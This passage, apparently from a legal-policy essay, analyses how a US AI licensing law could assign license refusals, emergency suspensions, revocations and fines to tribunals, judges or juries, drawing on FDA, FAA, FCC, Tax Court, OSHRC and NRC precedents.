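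New drugs are probably the best comparison. Companies sold medicines without federal approval until 1938, when Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale. The year before, a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. Like an AI developer, a drug company uses its own laboratories and money, needs no public resource, and sells something whose risks a buyer cannot easily check. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) make the first decision on whether to approve a drug, and the Supreme Court has never required an Article III judge to make it.

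The long acceptance of agencies deciding applications is not a holding that they may do so, and a court that reasoned as the Fifth Circuit did about vapes might want more historical support, although that case involved a fine. A ruling that agencies may not decide applications would put drug approvals in doubt along with AI licenses, so even a skeptical court would probably hesitate to issue one.

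### Training and deployment

The drug comparison works for deployment but not for training. A company can generally make a new compound in the laboratory without FDA approval, and the law applies when it wants to test the compound on people or sell it. Training a model is more like the laboratory work, because the developer has not released the model and may have no customers for it yet.

Congress can probably still regulate training. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because of the effect on the national market. But the power to ban training does not by itself make permission to train a public right, for the same reasons that apply to bread.

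The government's best argument on training is that the licensing decision is a forecast, and a trial about past events is a poor way to make forecasts. The developer has the better argument about liberty, since the law restricts what it does on its own premises. The training license is therefore legally less secure than the deployment license. A cautious drafter could drop it, impose security rules on large training runs, and require a license only for deployment, including use by the developer's own staff. The drawback is that a dangerous model might exist, and someone might steal it, before the regulator had decided anything.

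A developer may have spent more than $100 million on training a model before applying to deploy it. That spending makes a refusal more costly, but it does not give the developer a vested right if the law already required a license when training began. The developer also keeps the weights after a refusal and can add safeguards and reapply.

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify when a developer's entitlement begins. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Supreme Court noted that it had never held that applicants for a benefit, as distinct from people already receiving it, have an entitlement that due process protects. Applicants under the example statute have a good argument that they do, because the regulator must grant a license to anyone who meets the standards. Such an entitlement should not take away the tribunal's authority, since Social Security Administration officials decide who qualifies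 for benefits even though the agency must pay everyone who does.

### The hospital's claim and the safety certificate

None of these arguments would let the tribunal decide the hospital's negligence claim against the developer. Negligence suits descend from actions that common-law courts heard long before 1789, and this one meets both parts of Golden and Lee's definition in *Federalism, Private Rights, and Article III Adjudication*.

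The land claims Curtis used as his example in *Murray's Lessee* show how a public decision can leave a private claim untouched. Baude explains that the land commissioners' decisions were final against the government but not against a rival private claimant, who could still go to court. Similarly, a safety certificate could stop the regulator from denying that a model met the standards without stopping the hospital from proving that the developer was careless.

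The certificate could still affect the hospital's suit. In ordinary negligence law, following a safety regulation is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. A jury could hear that the model passed the government's tests and still find that the developer ignored later reports of attacks.

Congress could give the certificate more legal effect. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a heart catheter blocked an injured patient's claims under state law, because the medical-device statute expressly barred state requirements that differed from the federal ones. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection keep her award against the drug's maker, although the FDA had approved the label. Congress had not written a similar bar for prescription drugs. The example statute should therefore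 specify whether a certificate is a complete defense, some evidence of care or neither, so that courts do not have to decide this after someone has been hurt.

A statutory defense changes the law the judge applies, but the judge still decides the case. If Congress instead made the tribunal's finding that a developer took reasonable care binding on the hospital, it would raise a due process problem. The hospital took no part in the licensing hearing, and due process generally prevents a court from holding people to findings they had no chance to contest.

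If Congress wants the tribunal to handle compensation, it could follow the federal vaccine program. People injured by certain vaccines seek compensation from a government fund financed by a tax on each dose. Special masters at the Court of Federal Claims, an Article I tribunal, decide the claims, and a claimant who dislikes the result can reject it and sue the manufacturer, within limits. A levy on licensed developers could finance a similar fund for AI. The hospital would then be claiming money from the government, so a tribunal may decide the claim. The hospital could also keep its right to sue the developer in court.

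## Suspending a license, revoking it and fining violators

A developer whose first application fails keeps its model, its money and its existing business. Revocation, however, can force a developer to withdraw a product that millions of people use, and a fine takes its money. A tribunal can probably suspend or revoke a license if it follows a fair procedure, but it may be unable to fine a developer without a jury.

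### When a license becomes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's property without due process of law. Whether a license counts as property depends largely on the terms of the law that creates it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university did not rehire a professor when his one-year contract ended, and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that a person has property in a government benefit only if he has "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. The professor had no right to a hearing because nothing in his contract promised him a second year.

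A license that the regulator may take back only for listed reasons gives its holder such a claim. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover the damages claimed by the other side. The Court required the state, before suspending a license, to hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was at fault. Mark and Scher conclude that an AI company may likewise have a right to a hearing before it loses its license.

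*Oil States* suggests writing the power to revoke into every license, but doing so does not remove this right. The more precisely the law lists the grounds for revocation, the stronger the developer's argument that the license is its property until one of those grounds applies. A law that let the regulator revoke licenses at will would weaken that argument, but it would also let officials punish a company they disliked.

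Mark and Scher suggest licenses that lapse unless the holder renews them, so that nobody acquires an indefinite entitlement. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, 5 U.S.C. § 558(c), a holder that applies for renewal on time keeps its old license until the agency makes a final decision, as long as the license covers a continuing activity, which presumably includes running a model for customers. If the example statute's rule that a missed deadline counts as a refusal applied to renewals, the regulator could end a license by doing nothing, so the drafter should exempt renewals from that rule.

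### Notice, a chance to comply and a hearing

Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, section 558(c) also requires it to give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action, and an opportunity to show compliance or start complying. The agency may skip these steps if the violation was willful, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

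The chance to comply could matter a great deal in AI, because a developer whose model fails a safety test might fix the problem within days by adding a filter or restricting who can use the model. But safety is the whole purpose of the license, so a regulator could invoke the safety exception in almost every case. The example statute should set a short period for repairs and limit the exception to dangers that require immediate action. Some problems cannot be fixed. For example, neither the developer nor the regulator can recall copies of an open-weight model once users have downloaded them.

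The Constitution may require more than the statute does. The usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after reviewing his answers to a questionnaire and reports from doctors. He argued that he should have had an oral hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
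- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The first factor would favor a developer, because Eldridge could collect back payments if he won later, whereas a developer has no sure way to regain customers who have switched to a competitor. The third factor favors the regulator if the model is dangerous. Much therefore depends on the second factor, and applying it requires knowing what the parties disagree about. If they disagree over how an evaluator got a model to plan a cyberattack, questioning the evaluator could expose an error that documents would not. If they agree on the test results and dispute only whether the risk is acceptable, a live hearing adds much less.

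### Revocation without a trial

Two telecommunications cases show how little procedure a court may accept. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had authorized China Telecom (Americas), the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, to operate domestic and international transmission lines. In April 2020, several executive agencies recommended revoking that authority because of the risk of espionage and sabotage. The FCC ordered the company to explain why the agency should not begin revocation proceedings, and the company filed a 72-page brief with 15 exhibits. The FCC then opened the proceedings, took public comments and received another 62 pages from the company. It revoked the authorizations in November 2021 without a live hearing.

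In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision on two independent grounds: the security risk from Chinese government control, and the company's breach of written promises from 2007, including one to take "all practicable measures" to protect US records. China Telecom argued that the security risk was speculative because the FCC had not shown that the company had carried out an attack. The judges replied that the FCC "need not wait for a risk to materialize". An AI regulator would rely heavily on that sentence if it wanted to stop a model before anyone used it to cause harm. But the court was deferring to the government on national security, so a regulator worried about faulty medical advice, for example, should expect closer scrutiny.

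The government argued that section 558(c)'s safety exception applied, and the D.C. Circuit thought the company had no effective answer. The court added that the FCC had in any case given the company several chances to propose remedies. The company appeared to concede that it could not comply, since the FCC's main objection was to its owner. Most AI developers would be better placed to comply, because they can change a model more easily than a subsidiary can change its owner.

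China Telecom also lost under *Mathews*. It had not disputed that it was ultimately owned by the Chinese government or that it could monitor and misroute American communications, so the judges saw little that a live hearing would add. The case is weaker support than it first appears for deciding an AI revocation on written submissions, because a developer that contests the regulator's test results raises the kind of factual dispute that was missing from China Telecom's case.

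The record included classified evidence from foreign-intelligence surveillance. The FCC found that this evidence supported its decision but was not necessary to it. The judges privately read the classified evidence to check whether any of it might help the company, and found nothing that would, but they relied only on the unclassified record in their decision. The case therefore does not establish that an agency may revoke a license on secret evidence alone. The US government's current benchmark for models' cyber capabilities is classified, so a dispute over an AI license could easily raise that question.

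### A power to revoke that Congress did not mention

China Unicom (Americas), another subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, lost its authorizations in February 2022. It argued that the FCC had no power to revoke them. The Communications Act lets the FCC "issue" a certificate, refuse to issue it or attach conditions, but the section on certificates does not mention revocation.

In *China Unicom (Americas) Operations Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), the Ninth Circuit decided the question de novo and ruled for the FCC by two votes to one. Judge Daniel Collins reasoned that a power to issue certificates carries an implied power to revoke them, because otherwise no certificate could ever be undone. The company had conceded that the FCC could revoke a certificate as a penalty for misconduct, but could not identify a provision that expressly allowed this either. Judge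 Carlos Bea dissented, arguing that the power to grant certificates did not include a power to revoke them solely on the FCC's own initiative.

The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Ninth Circuit Review-Reviewed* reads the decision as creating a presumption that an agency that may grant a license may also revoke it. But the majority made the answer depend on the details of each statute, and another court might agree with Bea. That uncertainty is another reason for an AI law to state the power to revoke expressly.

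The FCC gave China Unicom 40 days to answer 13 questions and submit its evidence, gave the agencies and the public 40 days to respond, and gave the company 20 more days to reply. That is a reasonable timetable for a contested AI revocation. The appeal is a worse example, because a frontier model could be obsolete long before an appeal that slow ended. The FCC ordered the company to stop service within 60 days. In March 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to suspend the order, but it did not decide the case until December 2024.

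Both companies challenged the FCC's evidence and procedure, and China Unicom also challenged the agency's statutory authority. Neither decision settles whether Article III would require a judge, rather than an agency, to revoke a license. They are most useful for the narrower question of what an agency must do once it has the power to decide.

### An emergency suspension

Sometimes the regulator cannot wait even 100 days. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to act before any hearing when the danger is urgent, for example by seizing diseased food. Mark and Scher expect courts to let the government act first against a dangerous model too, even by terminating its license. Their examples support a temporary suspension more strongly than termination, because a suspended developer can still get its license back if the regulator was wrong.

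The hearing must then come quickly. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court let them suspend him without a prior hearing but found the law defective because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The example statute's 14-day suspension has a similar weakness, since a developer could lose major customers during two weeks off the market even if it won on day 15.

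Aviation law has a better procedure in section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot, an airline or an aircraft manufacturer if safety requires it. The FAA must ordinarily give the holder its reasons and a chance to respond first. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, and the appeal puts the FAA's order on hold.

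When the FAA notifies the board of an emergency, the FAA's order takes effect immediately. The certificate holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must decide within five days of the request. If it finds no emergency, the certificate is restored while the appeal continues. If it agrees with the FAA, the order stays in effect, but the board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of the FAA's notice. The board hears evidence and does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. The losing side may then be able to appeal to a federal court of appeals, which accepts the board's findings if substantial evidence supports them.

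In the early review, the board's administrative law judge has traditionally assumed that the FAA's allegations are true and asked only whether, if so, delay would endanger safety. A pilot who says the FAA has the wrong person may therefore have to wait for the full hearing to argue it. Under the same procedure, a developer who said the regulator had made a mistake in a test might also have to wait.

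Even so, the deadlines would greatly improve on what happened in June 2026, when Anthropic's two models were unavailable for almost three weeks. Under the aviation rules, a company that objected at once would have had a ruling on the emergency within about a week. The example statute should adopt the 48-hour and five-day limits, allow the developer to contest the test itself in the early review, and end the suspension on day 14 unless the tribunal has extended it after a hearing. Aviation's 60-day limit for the full appeal is probably too long for a product that competitors may overtake in a few months.

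### The phone companies' fines

After *Jarkesy*, it is harder to let a tribunal impose a fine than a suspension, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court approved one way for an agency to take part in fining violators. The case arose because AT&T and Verizon had sold their customers' location data, which carriers get when cell phones connect to nearby towers. The data went through intermediaries to companies that offered services such as roadside assistance. In 2018 news reports revealed serious abuses, including by a Missouri sheriff who had obtained location data by uploading irrelevant papers in place of a warrant.

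The FCC concluded that the carriers had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the data. It sent each carrier a notice of apparent liability, considered their written answers, and then, without a jury, issued forfeiture orders assessing about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon.

A carrier that receives such an order can challenge it in a federal court of appeals, which has no jury and defers to the FCC's findings of fact. The parties all assumed that a carrier must pay before seeking this review, but the justices did not decide whether that was correct. The carrier can instead do nothing, in which case the Department of Justice has five years to sue for the money. If it sues, the carrier gets a completely new trial.

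AT&T and Verizon paid their fines and appealed, arguing that the FCC had violated the Seventh Amendment. The Fifth Circuit agreed with AT&T, but the Second Circuit ruled against Verizon. In *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Seventh Amendment does not require a jury at any particular stage of a dispute, as long as a party can have a jury decide the facts before its legal obligations become final. He cited a 1915 case about railroads that had overcharged their customers. The Interstate Commerce Commission could find the facts and order a railroad to pay damages, but a customer could enforce the order only by winning a jury trial.

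Roberts then explained why the FCC's orders did not settle whether a carrier was liable. The FCC cannot seize a carrier's assets to collect the money. No interest accrues on an unpaid order, and the carrier faces no penalty for ignoring it. The FCC also may not hold the unpaid order against the carrier in other proceedings. The order's only legal effect is to let the Department of Justice sue. In that suit, the government must prove its case as though the FCC had never found any facts, and the carrier can also contest the FCC's reading of the law. In *Jarkesy*, by contrast, the SEC could collect its penalty by garnishing wages, and no jury would have reconsidered whether Jarkesy had broken the law.

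The carriers objected that an official finding of wrongdoing damages a company's reputation even if the company never pays. Roberts answered that a complaint or an indictment does the same, and neither requires a jury. The carriers also argued that the system pressured them to give up their right to a jury, because a carrier that wanted to clear its name could not force the government to sue. Roberts replied that if the government never sues, it never takes any money, so the right to a jury never arises.

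Justice Thomas agreed that the orders should be nonbinding from now on. He dissented because AT&T and Verizon had good reason to believe the orders were binding when they paid. Under the orders, payment "shall be made" within 30 days. At the time, many courts would not let a carrier challenge the FCC's legal conclusions in a collection suit, and no carrier had received a jury trial in one. The carriers had paid more than $100 million under protest, and Thomas would have given them a chance to proceed under the correct rule. The majority left open whether they could get a refund.

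His dissent suggests that if a fine under an AI law is only a proposal until a jury rules, the order should make that clear to the developer and avoid language that sounds like a command to pay.

### The unauthorized vape liquid

The vape seller's case, which the Fifth Circuit decided less than four weeks later, is the closest precedent for fining a company that releases an unlicensed model. Texas Tobacco Barn made and sold vape liquids in Lubbock, Texas. Federal law bars the sale of a new vape product until the FDA authorizes it. In 2020 the company asked the FDA to authorize more than 2,200 products, including several called "Barn Brewed Beetle Juice", and the FDA refused. The FDA later caught the company selling a version of Beetle Juice, and the company said it would stop making it. In May 2023 an inspector found it on sale again.

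The FDA sought to fine Texas Tobacco Barn $19,192 in a proceeding within the agency's parent department, Health and Human Services, though it could have asked a federal court to order the company to stop. An administrative law judge imposed the full amount. In *Texas Tobacco Barn v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), two of three Fifth Circuit judges held that the company had a right to a jury.

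The department conceded that the Seventh Amendment applied unless the case concerned a public right. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan still looked for similar actions at common law and found old ones against people who sold bad wine or cheated their customers. He then rejected the argument that protecting public health makes a case a public-rights case. *AT&T* did not help the government, because a court asked to collect an unpaid vape fine may not reconsider whether the fine was valid.

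Judge Dana Douglas, dissenting, pointed out that nobody had accused the company of selling spoiled goods or lying about them. It had sold a product without permission, which was not an offense at common law. In her view, the majority had confused the conduct the law punished with the harm it was meant to prevent. If laws were compared that broadly, almost any safety law would have a common-law precursor. She also thought that if Congress could ban a product, it might be able to require a license and let an agency deal with sellers who never obtained one.

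Her argument fits an AI licensing law well. Only a statute could make running a model without a license an offense, and a court using the Third Circuit's approach in *Axalta* might well uphold an in-house fine for it. The Fifth Circuit majority would probably focus on the danger that licensing is meant to prevent, and compare the case to negligence or nuisance. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication*, the Fifth Circuit had already found the FCC's claim against AT&T over phone data closely analogous to negligence, and the Supreme Court then decided the case without ruling on that point.

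The wording of the vape law also hurt the government. The law calls any unauthorized vape product "adulterated" and "misbranded", which made it easier to compare the case to a sale of spoiled or mislabeled food. An AI law should define the offense as operating without a license and avoid treating every unlicensed model as defective or deceptive.

The decision did not change the FDA's power to refuse authorization. In the Fifth Circuit, then, an agency may bar a company from selling a product but needs a jury to fine the company for selling it anyway.

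### Three ways to impose a fine

The drafter can choose among three ways of deciding whether a developer must pay a fine.

| Design | When the developer must pay | Who decides the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Binding fine | After the tribunal's order | The tribunal, with limited review by the D.C. Circuit |
| Nonbinding order | After the government wins a new trial | A jury, if either side asks for one |
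| Developer's choice | After the chosen body rules | The tribunal or a jury, as the developer prefers |

The binding fine is the fastest design, and it lets the people who understand the safety tests decide the whole dispute. *Atlas Roofing* still supports it for specific technical rules, but *Texas Tobacco Barn* weighs against it, and *Sun Valley Orchards* could remove that support entirely. If a court struck the design down, developers that had already paid would want refunds.

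The nonbinding order has the strongest legal basis, since all nine justices accepted the constitutional reasoning in June. At least 11 other federal statutes have similar procedures, according to a brief cited in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). One covers the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's penalties on hydropower operators, which operators are challenging in court. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* predicts that the government will win that challenge after *AT&T*. Its author works for a legal group that filed a brief supporting the FCC, but the prediction seems sound.

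Delay is one drawback. If the government took five years to collect a $300 million fine and the developer earned 5% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine would effectively cost the developer about $235 million. Another drawback is that the regulator would depend on the Department of Justice, whose lawyers may decline to sue. An administration could use that discretion to protect a favored company. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the regulator bring its own suits, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions.

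A developer may also pay a fine when it could safely ignore the order, because it needs the regulator's goodwill for its next model. To limit that pressure, an AI law should copy the rule that the FCC may not hold an unpaid order against a carrier. The tribunal could still consider the same conduct in a license case, where the developer could contest the facts again.

The jury could still use the tribunal's expertise at the trial. In the railroad case, the jury received the commission's report as evidence that the railroad could rebut, and Congress could probably give the licensing tribunal's report the same status. That would be somewhat riskier legally than copying the FCC's system exactly, because Roberts stressed that the FCC's findings carry no weight in a collection suit.

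Letting the developer choose the forum could save both sides a trial. Some companies would prefer a quick hearing before specialists, perhaps one that kept details of their security out of open court. The Congressional Research Service thinks *AT&T* offers some support for this design, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it directly. For the choice to be real, a developer that picked a jury should not face a higher fine or lose its license while it waited. The government would also have to accept that developers will choose the forum they expect to favor them.

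For an AI law, the best option is probably a nonbinding order that the developer may accept as final. A developer that trusted the tribunal could end the dispute by accepting the order. If it refused, the government would take the case to court.

### When a revocation is really a punishment

If fines require a jury and revocations do not, the regulator has an incentive to punish developers by revoking their licenses. In *Texas Tobacco Barn*, as in *Jarkesy*, the signs that a fine was punishment were that its amount depended on the seller's blame and record and that victims did not receive the money. Only some of these signs apply to a revocation, which collects no money.

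A court could ask what the developer must do to get the license back. If the regulator would restore it once the developer fixed a faulty safeguard, the revocation looks protective. A two-year ban that continued after the repair would look like punishment. It would also be suspicious if the regulator revoked licenses for the company's other models, which did not have the fault, or offered to drop the case in return for a payment.

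Misconduct can still be a legitimate reason to revoke a license. China Unicom reported that its state-owned parent effectively held about 52% of a company above it in the ownership chain, but that company had reported 79.9% in a securities filing. China Unicom also took nearly a year and a half to file a missing ownership notice after the FCC raised the problem. The FCC treated these failures as evidence that the company "cannot be trusted to cooperate" in future, and the Ninth Circuit accepted lack of candor as a separate ground for revocation. An AI regulator could reason the same way about a developer that hid test results, because the licensing system depends on honest reporting. It would have a weaker case for revoking a license over an old lie that no longer affected anyone's safety.

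A developer that proves its revocation was punitive might still not get a jury, because courts have mostly applied the Seventh Amendment to claims for money. It might instead get an Article III judge if a court extended the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Intuit* from advertising orders to licenses. The tribunal can make a revocation harder to challenge as punitive by stating in each decision what present danger justifies it and what the developer would have to do to regain its license.

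## Choosing the kind of tribunal and what existing ones have achieved

Congress could set up the example statute's licensing tribunal as a legislative court, a review body separate from the regulator, a group of boards inside the regulator, or a specialist court whose judges have life tenure. The federal government has tried all four. A separate review body would probably suit the statute best, but Congress would have to plan for vacancies. One such body lost its quorum in April 2023 and still had 36 undecided cases in June 2026.

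### The case for specialists and against them

A generalist judge can learn enough from expert witnesses to decide whether a failed safety test revealed a danger in the model or a mistake in the test. But the judge has to start again with each case, and the parties usually choose and pay the witnesses. Tribunal members who heard every license case would need less explanation, and should be quicker and more likely to treat similar safeguards alike.

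A specialist tribunal has less of an advantage in handling secrets. It could have secure rooms and staff trained to protect model weights. But Article III judges can see classified evidence in their cases without a security clearance, while tribunal members would presumably need one from the executive branch. Officials could then keep an unwelcome member off a case by withholding the clearance.

Specialists may also lean toward one side. Oren-Kolbinger's *Do Tax Judges Favor the Tax Authority?* compared rulings by specialist and generalist judges in Israeli district courts and found the specialists more inclined toward the tax authority. The comparison does not show which group was right, since specialists may be better at spotting a taxpayer's weak argument. AI specialists could instead lean toward industry, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies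 that build them.

A tribunal that hears only one kind of case may also develop a narrow view of the law. One remedy is to let specialists decide first and generalists hear the appeal. In 1990 the New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report 639* supported that arrangement for taxes and favored leaving appeals with the regional courts, partly because disagreement among them could help tax law develop. The example statute also has generalists hear appeals, but it sends them all to the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court could disagree. That loss is small because there would be so few cases.

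Independence is the hardest problem because a small tribunal depends on a few appointments and a modest budget, and few people outside its field will notice if a president or Congress lets it decline.

### Who prosecutes and who decides

The main examples differ most in how far the judges are from the agency whose decision they review.

| Tribunal | Who argues the government's side | Who decides | Where appeals go |
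|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Court | Lawyers for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | A judge with a 15-year term | Regional courts of appeals |
| Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims | Lawyers for the Department of Veterans Affairs | Judges with 15-year terms | Federal Circuit |
| Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission | Labor Department lawyers | An administrative law judge, then three commissioners | Courts of appeals |
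| National Transportation Safety Board | Federal Aviation Administration lawyers | An administrative law judge, then a five-member board | Courts of appeals |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing boards | The commission's own staff | Three board members, then the commission | Courts of appeals |
| Court of International Trade | Justice Department lawyers | Judges with life tenure | Federal Circuit |
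| Commerce Court (1910–1913) | Justice Department lawyers | Five judges with life tenure | Supreme Court |

### The Tax Court and its thousands of cases

In a typical Tax Court case, the IRS claims that someone owes more tax, and the taxpayer challenges the claim before paying. A developer contesting a refused license would be in a similar position, because in both cases a private party disputes an agency's decision before an outside body.

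The U.S. Tax Court's workload is very different from what an AI tribunal would face. According to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the court received 18,549 cases in the year to September 2025 and closed 20,961. It issued only 187 opinions, since most cases settle or end without a trial. Taxpayers represented themselves in about 78% of the new cases. Judges generally issue an opinion within a year of trial, but that does not include the wait for the trial itself. The court also hears corporate disputes over more than a billion dollars, which are a better comparison for AI, but it does not separate them in its published totals.

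Losing parties appealed 114 Tax Court cases that year. Judge Wesley of the Second Circuit, citing a 1999 review of earlier studies, mentioned a common view that appeals courts rarely reverse the Tax Court. Even if that is still true, it is weak evidence that the Tax Court decides well, because the reversal rate depends on which cases people appeal. For example, in Federal Tax Procedure's *On Win Loss Records on Appeal* (2025), a former government tax lawyer reports handling 11 government appeals from district courts and losing seven. Those appeals were often difficult because a judge or jury had already rejected the government's position.

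The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims reviews the record from the Board of Veterans' Appeals instead of holding trials. The Federal Circuit reversed it in 9% of appeals in the year to September 2025, according to its *Appeals Filed, Terminated, and Pending*. That rate mostly reflects how the veterans court handled questions of law, because the Federal Circuit generally does not review the facts in veterans' cases.

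Tax Court judges serve fifteen-year terms, but those terms have not protected the court's budget. The court says its $55 million appropriation for 2026 does not cover its regular costs, and it planned to make up the difference with $10 million in temporary funding. An AI tribunal with a few wealthy litigants might get even less sympathy from the committees that fund it.

### Review bodies that ran out of members

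The workplace safety commission from *Atlas Roofing* is the clearest example of a review body separate from the regulator, the Labor Department. One of the commission's 12 administrative law judges hears the evidence, and the three commissioners can review the judge's decision.

The judges have become slower even as their caseload has shrunk, which shows that a small docket does not guarantee quick decisions. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) analyzed hundreds of appeals and found that the judges' time per case had risen from less than 18 months in 2015 to more than two years. Over the same period, the number of cases before them fell by more than half.

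The commissioners' record is worse. They need two members to decide a case and have had at most one since April 2023. The last one retired in April 2025, leaving at least 32 cases waiting, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Sole Safety Review Commissioner Retires, Halting Panel Functions* (2025). The Senate confirmed a new member that October, but National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025) notes that one commissioner cannot issue decisions. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for June 2026* (2026) shows 36 cases at the start of the month and the same 36 at the end.

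These cases are stuck because there are two levels of decision. If no commissioner calls a case up for review, the judge's ruling becomes final and the loser can go to a court of appeals. Once a commissioner has called it up, the parties have to wait for a quorum. A developer in that position could lose its market without receiving a ruling it can appeal.

A similar commission for mine safety was heading for the same trouble in 2026. The Trump administration fired one member in May, and two others' terms were due to end in August, which would leave it without a quorum. Members must be experts in mine safety, and the administration had named no replacements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). The shortage of independent experts is worse in AI, so requiring every member to be one could leave seats empty for years.

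The National Transportation Safety Board, whose emergency deadlines the example statute should borrow, mainly investigates accidents and decides appeals from pilots and airlines as a sideline. This gives its members plenty to do when few appeals arrive, an advantage the other two commissions lack. An AI tribunal could similarly investigate serious incidents, as long as members who had investigated an incident did not later judge a license case about it.

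### Boards inside the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and employs the people who judge disputes over those licenses. The Atomic Energy Act lets it appoint three-member boards, with one member qualified to run hearings and two with technical or other suitable qualifications. The agency's staff appear before the board as a party. The commission voted in 1990 to abolish its separate appeal panel and now reviews board decisions itself when it chooses to, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*.

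The NRC's docket is closest in size to what an AI tribunal might have. The NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel (ASLBP)* page lists the boards' 2025 decisions with numbers only up to eight. But NRC disputes often begin when a community or public-interest group objects to a license that the applicant and the staff both support. The example statute has no such objectors, and its typical dispute would be between the applicant and the regulator.

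The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposed rule from March, reports that the agency granted 60% of hearing requests over 20 years. Of eight successful applications to build and operate large reactors, four went through an evidentiary hearing. The agency's model schedule allowed about nine months for that stage, but the average hearing took substantially longer. An applicant spent an estimated 3,925 hours on a contested case, or about $1.8 million at the NRC's assumed rate. A frontier developer could easily afford that, so delay would matter to it far more than legal fees.

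Much of the delay came from the NRC's own procedures. Hearings generally did not start until the staff had finished reviewing the application, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes many of the longest steps to choices within the commission's control. Under the final rule, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after a board accepts an issue for decision. The targets are about a year for most cases and about six months for the simplest, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule is too new to show whether the NRC will meet them.

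Mixing lawyers and engineers on one board is worth copying, but placing the board inside the regulator is harder to justify for AI. The same agency would write the safety standards, refuse the license and make the final decision on whether the refusal was right. A developer that suspected officials of favoring a competitor would have little reason to trust that decision.

### Specialist courts with life tenure

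The Court of International Trade hears disputes over customs and trade. Like the modern successor to the customs court in *Bakelite*, it belongs to the judicial branch, and the Justice Department defends the government there. According to U.S. Courts' *Cases Filed, Terminated, and Pending*, it received 292 cases in the year to September 2025, closed 327 and had 4,586 pending. Importers often put their suits on hold while the court decides a test case on the same question, so dividing pending cases by closed ones, which gives 14 years, is a misleading estimate of the wait.

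The Court of International Trade can decide major cases quickly. In 2025 it ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs about six weeks after a group of small importers sued. The Supreme Court struck the tariffs down in February 2026, and importers had filed around 2,000 suits for refunds by early March, according to Insurance Journal's *Tariff-Refund Seekers Flock to Little-Known US Trade Court* (2026). On March 4 the trade court ordered customs officials to recalculate the duties where possible for all importers of record, including those that had not sued, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… the Court of International Trade’s Order*. The first ruling is the better precedent for AI because it shows specialist judges deciding a huge case promptly and against a sitting president. The refund order worked because thousands of importers had the same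 problem, but a handful of AI developers with different models would not.

The Federal Circuit reversed the trade court in 22% of appeals in the year to September 2025, compared with 17% for district courts and 10% for all sources. This is weak evidence that the specialists did badly, because the Federal Circuit decided only 37 trade appeals and reversed about eight. The rate was also ten percentage points higher than in the previous quarter's table.

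Appeals are also slow. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Median Time to Disposition in Cases Terminated* puts the median for decided cases at 19 months in 2025, up from 11 months in the first year of its ten-year table. A fast tribunal would not help a developer much if the appeal took that long.

The Commerce Court shows what can happen to a specialist court that loses political support. Congress created it in 1910 to review the Interstate Commerce Commission's orders. Its five judges were to serve there for up to five years and could also sit on the ordinary appeals courts. They reversed many of the commission's orders, and the Supreme Court overturned many of their decisions, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Commerce Court, 1910-1913*. The encyclopedia entry *Commerce Court* adds that Democrats in Congress saw the court as a threat to railroad regulation.

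One of the judges, Robert Archbald, had meanwhile used his position to arrange business deals with railroads that could appear before him. The House impeached him in July 1912, and the Senate removed him the following January. President Taft vetoed a bill to abolish the court, but President Wilson supported a later one, and the court closed at the end of 1913. The remaining judges kept their life tenure and moved to other courts.

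An AI court could attract the same hostility, because every case would involve the same few powerful companies. If it ruled for developers in its first three cases, critics would call it captured whether or not the rulings were right.

### How little a handful of cases can show

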